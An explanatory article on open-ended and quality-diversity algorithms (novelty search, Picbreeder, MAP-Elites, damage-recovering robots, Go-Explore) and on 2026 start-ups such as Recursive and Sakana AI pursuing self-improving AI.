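# Open-ended algorithms as a route to superhuman AI

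## What is an open-ended algorithm?

An open-ended algorithm is a computer program designed to keep producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs. It has no final task, and it stores what it finds and starts new attempts from the stored results. Its products, called artifacts, may be robot controllers, tasks for another program to learn, pieces of software or mathematical proofs. Most programs, by contrast, work towards an end. A route planner stops once it finds the shortest route, and a program that learns chess improves until it plays about as well as its design allows, after which further running adds little.

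Jeff Clune (a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia), Kenneth Stanley and others argue that open-ended algorithms could produce AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and then artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI). ASI is AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Biological evolution, an open-ended process, has already produced general intelligence once, and they think programming such a process may be easier than designing an intelligence by hand. In the strongest version of this view, open-ended algorithms are the only route to ASI.

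### Evolution and technology

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, contrast machine learning with evolution. A machine-learning program runs, produces one solution or a few, and then stops. Evolution on Earth looks to them like a single run of a single algorithm. It began with something like one simple cell, and over billions of years it produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain, without anyone having set these as goals and without stopping at any of them. Some products also made others possible. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and once they existed, animals such as giraffes could survive by eating leaves high above the ground.

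Human culture and technology are the other existing example. Earlier results are stored in books, tools and people's memories, and an inventor can build on any of them. Spectacle makers ground lenses with no thought of a telescope, and someone later made one by lining up two lenses. Stanley and colleagues find the same pattern in mathematics, where relaxing one of Euclid's axioms led to non-Euclidean geometry, and in law, where people look for loopholes in the rules and legislators respond with new rules.

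The evidence for how long such a process can last comes from a few billion years of life on one planet and a far shorter history of technology. This doesn't establish the claim on the homepage of Recursive, a start-up Clune co-founded, that biological and cultural evolution "have no ceiling and keep innovating forever". Stanley and colleagues concede that "never" is a strong word for a process that merely hasn't ended yet. Still, biological and cultural evolution do show that a process without a fixed goal can keep inventing for a very long time and can produce minds. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had managed to program such a process.

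### Some terms from machine learning

A simulated two-legged robot, for example, might have to cross a flat strip of ground. The program that moves its joints is the agent. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the robot behaves better. The environment is the simulated world, including the ground and gravity, plus the task and its scoring rule, which might give one point for each metre covered. Those points are the reward. If the agent improves by trying movements and repeating the ones that earned points, its training is called reinforcement learning.

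A search tries a candidate, measures it, and uses the measurement to choose what to try next. An evolutionary algorithm is a search that uses the breeder's method. It might start with a hundred controllers filled with random numbers and let each one walk. Selection keeps the ten that got furthest. Mutation copies those ten and randomly changes a few numbers in each copy. Then the copies walk, and the cycle repeats.

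Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that beats everything a small change could reach but is much worse than something further away. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes an example from POET, a system that generates obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them. On flat ground, some agents learned to shuffle along half-kneeling, dragging one leg, because that was good enough. Walking upright would have been better, but a robot halfway between kneeling and standing probably falls over, scores less than the shuffler and drops out of the population.

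Open-ended algorithms differ from ordinary ones largely in that they keep an archive of earlier results. They start new attempts from any of these results, including ones that score badly on whatever people currently care about. Some will be stepping stones, meaning results that make later results reachable, often without resembling them. Spectacle lenses, for example, were a stepping stone to the telescope. Since nobody can tell beforehand which results will become stepping stones, it is useful to keep a great variety.

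A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large neural network trained on a broad range of data. Researchers now use foundation models inside open-ended algorithms to write programs, rewrite them, and judge whether ideas are new.

### From artificial life to language models

The study of open-ended algorithms grew out of artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce the workings of living things in software. They built small digital worlds and filled them with creatures that competed and reproduced. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, the creatures were pieces of computer code; in other worlds, they were animals with three-dimensional bodies that fought each other. The researchers hoped the creatures would keep becoming more varied and complex, as life on Earth has, and were not trying to solve any particular problem.

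In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced the activity statistics, a set of measurements of how open-ended a simulated world is. Geb, a world by Alastair Channon, passed at the highest level, but this convinced few people. Stanley and colleagues recall that anyone watching could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but not much after that. Part of the trouble is that innovation depends on a point of view. Gears on a bicycle, for example, are an improvement only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them. Researchers have since proposed a formal definition that includes the observer, under which a system is open-ended if a given observer finds its output both new and learnable.

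Stanley and Joel Lehman meanwhile applied the idea outside the digital worlds. Their novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the goal and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, so it can run on almost any problem where a program can compare behaviours. But it ran out of interesting behaviours within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or places to go in a maze. After that, it found only jittery variants that counted as new. Stanley and colleagues concluded that a fully open-ended system has to generate new problems along with new solutions, as evolution did when it produced trees, which created new problems for other organisms to solve.

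They wrote the 2017 essay to recruit people to work on open-endedness, which they argued was a grand challenge on a par with AI that almost nobody had heard of. They thought it was achievable because a process that generates many things may be simpler to write down than the most complicated thing it generates. The brain, for example, has trillions of connections, but the procedure that led to it might be short. They had not demonstrated this, and a process that is simple to describe may still be too slow to be practical. They also recounted how able people had tried for decades and fallen far short of nature.

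To give an idea of what a recipe might contain, the essay listed four conditions that Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014:

- An individual must pass some nontrivial test, the minimal criterion, before it may reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of passing that test.
- Individuals must themselves decide how and where they interact with the world.
- There must be no limit, in principle, on how large and complex individuals can become.

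The list was provisional. By the time the essay appeared, Stanley accepted that a system might not need the third condition if every individual could interact with every other.

The work was by then moving into mainstream machine learning. Stanley, Lehman and Clune had joined Uber AI Labs, where they and Rui Wang built POET. In 2019 Clune coined the term AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) for algorithms that themselves learn how to produce general AI. He moved to OpenAI early in 2020, and according to Heaven, it hired most of his Uber team a few months later.

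Language models changed the methods again. Random mutation is a poor way to alter a program, since most random edits to working code break it. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Stanley and others at OpenAI had a language model propose the edits, so that the changes resembled ones a programmer might make. Other groups later used foundation models to invent tasks and to judge which were worth attempting. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a system whose artifacts are coding agents, meaning programs that write and edit software. The system picks an agent from its archive, has a foundation model write a new version, and runs that version through a set of programming tests. Relying on language models weakens the analogy with nature somewhat, because the search starts from an enormous stock of human writing, while evolution started from next to nothing.

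### Who is working on it at the end of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code, which connects open-ended algorithms with the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI that is in turn better at building the next. A system can have one of these properties without the other. POET is open-ended, but its agents never modify the program that trains them, and a system could repeatedly rewrite itself to raise one fixed score without being open-ended. People in the field still tend to equate the two ideas. For example, Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing.

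Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, came out of stealth on 13 May 2026. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported a valuation of $4.65 billion and fewer than 30 staff in London and San Francisco. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. His co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who led the open-endedness and self-improvement teams at Google DeepMind. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, a lead investor, also lists Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi as co-founders.

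*AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, published by The Decoder at the launch, quotes the company's thesis that "the fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that improves itself using open-ended algorithms. In *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026), Socher says that asking an AI to make something else better is just improvement, and that Recursive wants to automate the whole research process, from coming up with an idea to carrying it out and checking it. It plans to start with AI research and later extend this to other fields, eventually including physical ones.

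Recursive's first results came in June, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which describes a system that comes up with an idea, writes the code for it, tests it, and uses the outcome to pick its next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks, two for training language models efficiently and one for speeding up the code that runs on graphics chips. It works towards a target objective in each case, so the results show automated research on set problems but do not yet show a system that finds its own problems. In July the company agreed to spend $410 million on computing from Amazon Web Services over several years, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Clune told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that he put the chance of self-improving AI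 at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, opened its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026. Its paper *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out a plan in four phases. The company wants first to build models designed from the start to work as agents, and then to have those models carry out research unaided. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of their own architectures. The last phase is to make all this cheap enough for countries and institutions without giant data centres. Recursive says on its homepage that it is time to "massively scale up" such systems, while Sakana is looking for the loop that needs the fewest trials.

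Sakana has a longer public record. Its AI Scientist generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Clune (2026) reported in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that one of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving machines for more than three decades, is involved with the new lab as Sakana's chief scientific adviser (Sakana AI, *Company info*).

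Universities are involved in much of this. Researchers at the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with Sakana. Oxford and Cambridge took part in an earlier Sakana project in which language models devised better ways of training language models. MIT took part in another Sakana project, in which programs written by language models compete in the programming game Core War. Some researchers, including Clune and Rocktäschel, work at both companies and universities. Outsiders can learn more about the methods from the joint papers than from Recursive's founders, whom Schlak found guarded about their exact approach.

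## Why might a search without a goal reach hard goals?

Rewarding a search for getting closer to its goal can lead it away from the best solution. Researchers call this deception. Suppose robots in a maze are scored by how close they end up to the exit, which lies to the north. A corridor runs north from the starting point but ends at a wall just short of the exit, and the only open route begins by going south. A robot that drives north and stops at the wall scores well. A robot that turns south and ends up further from the exit than it began scores badly, so the search makes no copies of it, even though it had found the start of the right route.

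Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers outward. To get free, they must first push their fingers together, which a score based on apparent progress would penalize. Keeping a more varied population or accepting some temporary losses makes a search less likely to get stuck, but the search still follows a misleading score. A researcher can also set easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, as long as somebody already knows the intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to stop using the score.

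### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, kept the evolutionary cycle of selection and mutation but rewarded candidates for novelty instead of progress. Novelty search goes through these steps:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a maze robot, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
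2. Compare that description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds earlier candidates that were novel when they first appeared.
3. Find the k most similar ones, the candidate's nearest neighbours, and take the mean distance to them. This is the candidate's novelty.
4. Copy and mutate the candidates with the highest novelty.
5. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

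The novelty of a candidate x is ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 in the maze. Their program raised the archive's novelty threshold when too many candidates were getting in and lowered it when none were.

For example, suppose k = 2 and the threshold is 3, with positions in metres. The exit is at (5, 11), behind a wall, and three earlier robots stopped at (5, 2), (5, 8) and (5, 9). Robot A stops at (5, 10). Its two nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 metres away, so its novelty is 1.5. Robot B stops at (1, 5), which is 5 metres from both (5, 2) and (5, 8), so its novelty is 5. A score for closeness would favour A, which is 1 metre from the exit, over B, which is about 7 metres away. Novelty search selects B and stores it in the archive because its novelty is above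 the threshold. If another robot later stops at (1, 5), its nearest neighbours are 0 and 5 metres away, so its novelty is 2.5 and the reward for going there is smaller.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search without a goal need not wander forever, because countless different neural networks produce the same behaviour and the walls of a maze limit where a robot can stop. The first robots run into walls. Once the archive contains most of the ways of doing that, only a robot that steers around a wall can score highly for novelty. The program stops when a robot reaches the exit, but it never uses the exit to choose parents.

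### Mazes and a pair of legs

Lehman and Stanley tested this on two mazes, running each method 40 times with up to 250,000 evaluations per run (one evaluation is one robot's attempt). They always evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, which starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. They changed only the reward between methods. As a check, they also ran a version that selected parents at random.

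| Maze | Reward | Runs that solved it (of 40) | Mean evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to exit | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to exit | 3 | – |
| Hard | Random | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley added a harder test, a simulated pair of legs with no torso, which could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. They described its behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at each second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, the controllers evolved for novelty travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved for distance. The best controllers travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance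 settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewarded falling over in a new way, and some of those falls probably involved leg movements that were useful for walking.

Four metres in 15 seconds is still a poor walk. Both experiments also compare only two rewards within one evolutionary algorithm, so they don't show that rewarding novelty works better than every method that pursues a goal. Lehman and Stanley warned readers against concluding that novelty search is "better" and said only that a search can use information other than its distance from a goal.

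A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a LessWrong post about the pair's later book, suggests that a better measure of progress would be enough, such as the estimates in A-star, a standard route-finding algorithm. This seems right for a maze, where a score based on the length of the open path still ahead of the robot would remove the deception. But computing that score requires a map of the maze, and there is no equivalent map for an unsolved scientific problem.

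### The argument against objectives

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the lesson of the maze to invention, science and other human pursuits. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scoring closeness to a goal works when the steps towards the goal resemble it.
2. An ambitious goal is many stepping stones away, and most of them don't resemble it.
3. Nobody can identify those stepping stones in advance, so a search that scores closeness will throw many of them away.
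4. People can often tell that something is new and interesting without knowing what it will lead to.
5. A search that collects new and interesting things will therefore find more of the stepping stones to great achievements than a search that aims at the achievements.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in deciding where to search next.

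Computers are one historical example. The first electronic ones depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio. Someone who had set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have started with vacuum tubes. Another example is the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar, where someone trying to improve kitchens would have had no reason to start. During the Second World War, engineers built magnetrons, which generate microwaves, for radar. Percy Spencer, who worked on magnetrons at Raytheon, noticed that a chocolate bar in his pocket had melted near one, and this led to the oven.

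The book allows for goals that are "sufficiently modest", but concludes that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives" and that the best way to reach them is to have no objective at all. The mathematician Reuben Hersh, who quotes the passage on modest goals in his review, *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (2015), welcomed this conclusion as support for curiosity-driven science and applied it to cancer and poverty. The mazes and the pair of legs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but Stanley and Lehman also had evidence from a website for breeding pictures.

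### Picbreeder

*Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a large online experiment of the same name. The experiment opened in 2008 and ran for about eight years. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. After some rounds, the visitor could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue from it. A small neural network produced each picture by taking the position of each pixel and computing its brightness or colour. Mutations changed the network instead of individual pixels, so one mutation could alter the whole picture.

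Most pictures that such networks can produce are meaningless blobs, yet visitors found faces, butterflies, cars and a skull. The skull emerged after 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set six published pictures as goals. They made 20 attempts at each picture using Picbreeder's software, but replaced the human visitors with a score for similarity to the target.

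| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Each generation of a goal-driven run had 150 pictures, and a run could last 30,000 generations. A failed attempt at the skull therefore went through 4.5 million pictures, while the 74 generations that led to the original skull contained about 1,100. The goal-driven runs that succeeded produced larger networks. Their networks for the crescent averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original.

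The software and the type of network can't explain the failures, since they had already produced these pictures. A poor measure of likeness might, so Woolley and Stanley tested theirs. They fixed the correct network structure for the simple pattern and evolved only its five weights (the adjustable numbers on the connections), and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate measure would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower.

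One weakness of this comparison is that Picbreeder never had to produce a skull, and probably wouldn't if it ran again. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that already existed, after thousands of other sessions had led to different pictures, and then tested whether the goal-driven search could reach those specific targets. They accept that the skull appeared only once, but reply that Picbreeder does reliably produce interesting pictures.

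Picbreeder and the maze support different claims. In the maze, novelty search reached a place chosen in advance because the robots gradually spread over most of the floor. A search in Picbreeder can't cover the possible pictures this way because there are far too many. Picbreeder is good evidence that a search without an overall goal can reach things that are very hard to reach on purpose, but such a search is much less helpful to somebody who wants one particular thing.

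The visitors also brought human taste, which novelty search doesn't have. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, foundation models that handle both images and text, without giving them a target. The models' pictures were less varied than the human ones, and they took smaller steps between published pictures. In one human lineage a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car, while the models got to a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the models kept returning to the same kinds of images, although giving them many different personalities helped a good deal. Dropping the goal evidently isn't enough to match what people did on the site. Their results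 also depended heavily on their ability to recognise what is interesting, the fourth step of Stanley and Lehman's argument.

### Two skulls that look the same

Woolley and Stanley failed to evolve the skull when they made it the goal, but gradient descent, another goal-driven method, can draw it. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks. It calculates which small change to each weight would bring the output closer to the target, then changes all the weights at once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) used it to reproduce the skull almost exactly. The Picbreeder network first had to be rearranged into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on its original structure. In this case, then, a search for a named goal succeeded given a suitable network, and the argument from deception is weaker for gradient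 descent than for evolution.

Each neuron in the two networks computes a value for every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues then displayed each neuron's values as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures from the 12 inner layers are irregular patchworks, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

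They also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, but the picture is still a skull. Changing weights in the other network distorts the picture in meaningless ways. They call the second network's way of representing the picture a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, as several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

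Their explanation is the order in which features were discovered. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, well before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored finding symmetry first. If this is right, a search that optimizes directly for its goal can succeed and still produce something that is hard to build on, which matters a great deal if the result is meant to be a stepping stone.

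The evidence comes from a close look at the skull and two other Picbreeder images. The researchers published all the weights, so readers can check whether the ones shown were picked to flatter the result. They also moved many weights together in random directions, in case the trained network is orderly in some combination of neurons that a neuron-by-neuron view would miss. The Picbreeder skull still varied more sensibly than the trained network's.

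The cause of the difference is harder to determine. Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in having human visitors, who tend to like symmetry, and in using NEAT, which starts with small networks. Woolley and Stanley's networks were oversized even though NEAT produced them, which suggests that the goal is at least partly responsible. Sakana AI's skull, evolved by the vision-language models, was less fractured than the one from gradient descent but less orderly than the one humans evolved.

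Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, gets both right. With more training data, GPT-4 may have learned addition as one general skill, or it may only have learned the cases GPT-3 got wrong. We can't tell which from its answers alone. A network trained on a single picture of a skull also gets little evidence that skulls in general are symmetric. Training one on thousands of skulls would be a fairer test, which Kumar and colleagues leave for future work.

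### Objections to the argument

Novelty search can fail when there are too many easy ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. A robot could earn a high novelty score by stopping at a fresh spot outside, without learning anything about the maze. In the enclosed maze, describing each robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, barely changed how long novelty search took, so the number of possible behaviours can't fully explain the failure. Success depends on whether a robot has to learn something useful in order to do something new, and most real problems have no built-in constraints that ensure this.

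Somebody also has to choose how to describe behaviour, and that choice can bring in information about the goal. Describing a robot by where it stops works well largely because the goal is to reach a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley described robots only by their distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, because robots in quite different parts of the maze now counted as the same. But the description can be crude: with the maze divided into just 16 squares, the search still succeeded, though it took about three times as many evaluations. Choosing a description takes some knowledge of the problem, but much less than knowing the route.

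A search for novelty also does not reward improving a solution once it has been found. Lehman and Stanley suggest using a goal-driven search to fine-tune the results. Later methods, known as quality diversity, combine the two approaches by keeping the best solution of each kind.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than the experiments. Stanley and Lehman start from successes and trace them back, which will always turn up surprising ancestors, and they leave out the curiosities that led nowhere. Picbreeder avoids this hand-picking, at least for pictures, because it recorded the ancestry of its published pictures, including the dull ones. Kumar and colleagues report that most Picbreeder images came from ancestors that didn't resemble them.

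Moreover, many inventions were goals from the start. The United States set out in 1961 to land people on the Moon and did it in 1969. Stanley and Lehman can answer that this was a modest goal in their sense, since rockets were already carrying people into space. Matuschak, in online notes on their book, says that objectives mislead when the goal is more than one stepping stone away. That answer is reasonable only if people can judge the distance beforehand. Otherwise, any goal that somebody reaches can be called modest afterwards.

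The history of the computer fits both sides. Scientific American recounts that Lord Kelvin and his brother built a machine that could produce a year's tide chart in four hours, but they never managed to link enough such devices to solve equations with many variables. People who were trying to automate calculation were stuck until the radio industry supplied vacuum tubes, which nobody had developed for that purpose. But turning the tubes into computers still took people who wanted to calculate and could see how the tubes would help.

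Stanley and Lehman's best reply is probably to distinguish individuals' goals from a goal for the whole search. Woolley and Stanley note that some Picbreeder visitors had a picture in mind, although the site as a whole had no target. Radar engineers also had a definite goal, as did Spencer after he saw the chocolate melt. On this view, people can pursue any goals they like, as long as they don't all use the same goal to decide which results to keep. Stanley and Lehman would have to give up the advice to have no objective at all, but they could keep the part of their argument that the experiments support.

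## How does an archive of stepping stones work?

Novelty search doesn't try to improve the designs it finds. A single contest for speed does, but one fast design soon displaces all the others. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) repeats Lehman and Stanley's comparison of such a contest to a race between butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers, which wouldn't show how fast a butterfly can get.

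Quality diversity methods keep the best solution in each niche, where a niche is one kind of behaviour or one task. Lehman and Stanley's 2011 version, novelty search with local competition, gave each candidate one score for novelty and another for performance relative to its 15 nearest neighbours. So a slow crawler could survive if it crawled better than other crawlers.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

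Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler. The user picks a performance score and a few features in which variety would be useful, and divides each feature into intervals. This gives a grid of cells. Each cell stands for one niche and holds at most one solution, its elite. The program puts some random solutions into the grid and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored solution at random.
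2. Make a copy and vary it, by mutation or by mixing in parts of another stored solution.
3. Test the copy, measure its score and features, and find the cell that matches those features.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant, which the program then deletes. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Suppose the solutions are designs for walking robots and the score is speed in centimetres per second. The features are height and weight, each split into two intervals, so the grid has four cells. It starts with a short, light robot that scores 10 and a tall, heavy one that scores 12.

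| Round | Parent | Offspring | Occupant of the offspring's cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light (10) | Tall, light (6) | None | Stored |
| 2 | Tall, heavy (12) | Tall, heavy (9) | Tall, heavy (12) | Discarded |
| 3 | Tall, light (6) | Tall, heavy (17) | Tall, heavy (12) | Replaces the occupant |

The parent in round 3 was in the archive as the best tall, light robot. A mutation gave its offspring bigger motors, which made the offspring heavy, so it competed for a different cell and won. This is an example of goal switching, in which a solution developed for one niche moves to another and outperforms the solution already there. The parent was the slowest robot in the archive, and a search that kept only the fastest designs would have discarded it in round 1.

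*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives two standard measures of an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here three out of four. The QD-score is the sum of the stored scores, here 10 + 6 + 17 = 33. The short, heavy cell may be empty because the search hasn't found such a robot yet, or because no such robot can walk.

### Evidence for goal switching

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and classified whether both the left and right halves contained an object. The two features were connection cost and modularity, the degree to which a network splits into separate groups of neurons. They compared MAP-Elites with novelty search with local competition, a search for accuracy alone, and random sampling, running each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more of the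 grid than the other methods, and with better networks. It also found better single networks than the search for accuracy, which was designed only to find one good network.

Mouret and Clune then traced where the elites had come from. Most parents were in nearby cells, and no parent in their sample was more than halfway across the grid. But over many generations, the four lineages they traced in full passed through many different regions. The search for accuracy was a weak baseline, because the task is deceptive and that search did nothing to preserve variety. Mouret and Clune also called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment.

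*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) suggests why a good solution for one niche is a useful starting point for another. Elites that behave very differently may still share much of their underlying description, as successful animal species do. If so, a mutated elite is more likely to be good at something than a random design.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried far more niches in their Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures. Its niches were the 1,000 categories of an image classifier, a neural network that names the object in a photograph, such as a church or an obelisk. Small networks like Picbreeder's drew the pictures. After each mutation, the classifier gave the new picture a confidence score for every category, and the picture replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher. Pictures therefore evolved through unrelated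 categories on the way to becoming recognisable objects.

The researchers also ran separate searches that each aimed at one category, and according to Mouret and Clune, the shared archive produced higher-scoring pictures than these did. *AI-GAs* (2019) adds that the networks behind the pictures were more compact and easier to adapt when goal switching was possible, which resembles the difference between the Picbreeder skull and its copies. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) reports that performance in another image task also relied on offspring winning cells other than their parents'.

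The classifier is the weak point. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown that a search can evolve pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence but people can't recognise. The higher scores are good evidence that goal switching helps a search find pictures the classifier scores highly, but weaker evidence that the pictures were better.

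### A robot that recovered from damage

An archive can also be useful after the search is over, because it may already contain a suitable solution if circumstances change (Mouret, *Quality Diversity Algorithms*). *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) tested this on a six-legged robot.

The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The researchers classified gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Using a simulation of the undamaged robot, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait it could find. According to Clune, each map took 40 million evaluations.

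Then they damaged the real robot. It had no sensors for diagnosing the fault and no prepared response. It only noticed that it was walking more slowly, and it did the following:

1. Pick a gait from the map that has a high predicted speed or a very uncertain one.
2. Try it and measure the real speed.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar gaits. If one gait that leans on a broken leg fails, the predictions for others that lean on it fall too.
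4. Stop when a tested gait is faster than 90 percent of the best prediction left in the map. A robot that has reached 0.23 metres per second can stop once no prediction is above 0.25.

The researchers made eight maps and tested each five times in each condition, for a total of 240 trials of the method. They compared the method with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
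|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight tries and 66 seconds to recover, and nearly always less than two and a quarter minutes. A robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage usually recovered within 30 seconds. When Cully and colleagues applied the same trial-and-error method directly to the 36 numbers, without a map, it found no working gait. Results were similar when they picked six features at random from a list of 63.

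The speed of recovery depends on extensive earlier work in a simulator. After the damage, the robot chooses among the gaits already in the map and doesn't build new ones from them. Even so, most of the 13,000 gaits were of no use for making an intact robot walk as fast as possible, and there would have been no reason to keep them in a search for the single fastest gait.

### Go-Explore and two Atari games

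Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are 1980s video games that reinforcement learning agents could not learn to play well. Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and so many actions lose points that agents learned to stand still. Researchers had tried giving agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, a method called intrinsic motivation, but these agents failed to score on Pitfall.

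In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) blamed two problems. One is detachment, where an agent loses track of a promising place. It might get halfway through one maze, then stray into a second and explore all of it. By then it has used up the bonuses on the path back to the first maze, and its neural network may have forgotten how to get there.

Derailment occurs when an agent is heading for a known destination but its exploration along the way stops it from getting there. Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by adding randomness to all of an agent's actions. If a route takes 200 exact actions and each action has a 5 percent chance of a fatal random change, the agent will complete the route with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about once in 28,500 attempts.

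Go-Explore, which its designers describe as an enhanced version of MAP-Elites, separates returning to a known situation from exploring beyond it. It shrinks the game screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and treats situations with the same image as one cell. For each cell it stores a saved game, the actions that led there, and the score and length of that route. It then chooses a cell, loads the saved game, takes up to 100 random actions, and stores any new cells it reaches. If it finds a route to a known cell that scores higher, or is shorter with the same score, it replaces the old route. This phase uses no neural network.

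The resulting routes work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. In a second phase, the program trains a neural network on these routes while adding randomness to the game. The network starts close to the end of a route and practises until it matches the recorded score, then starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

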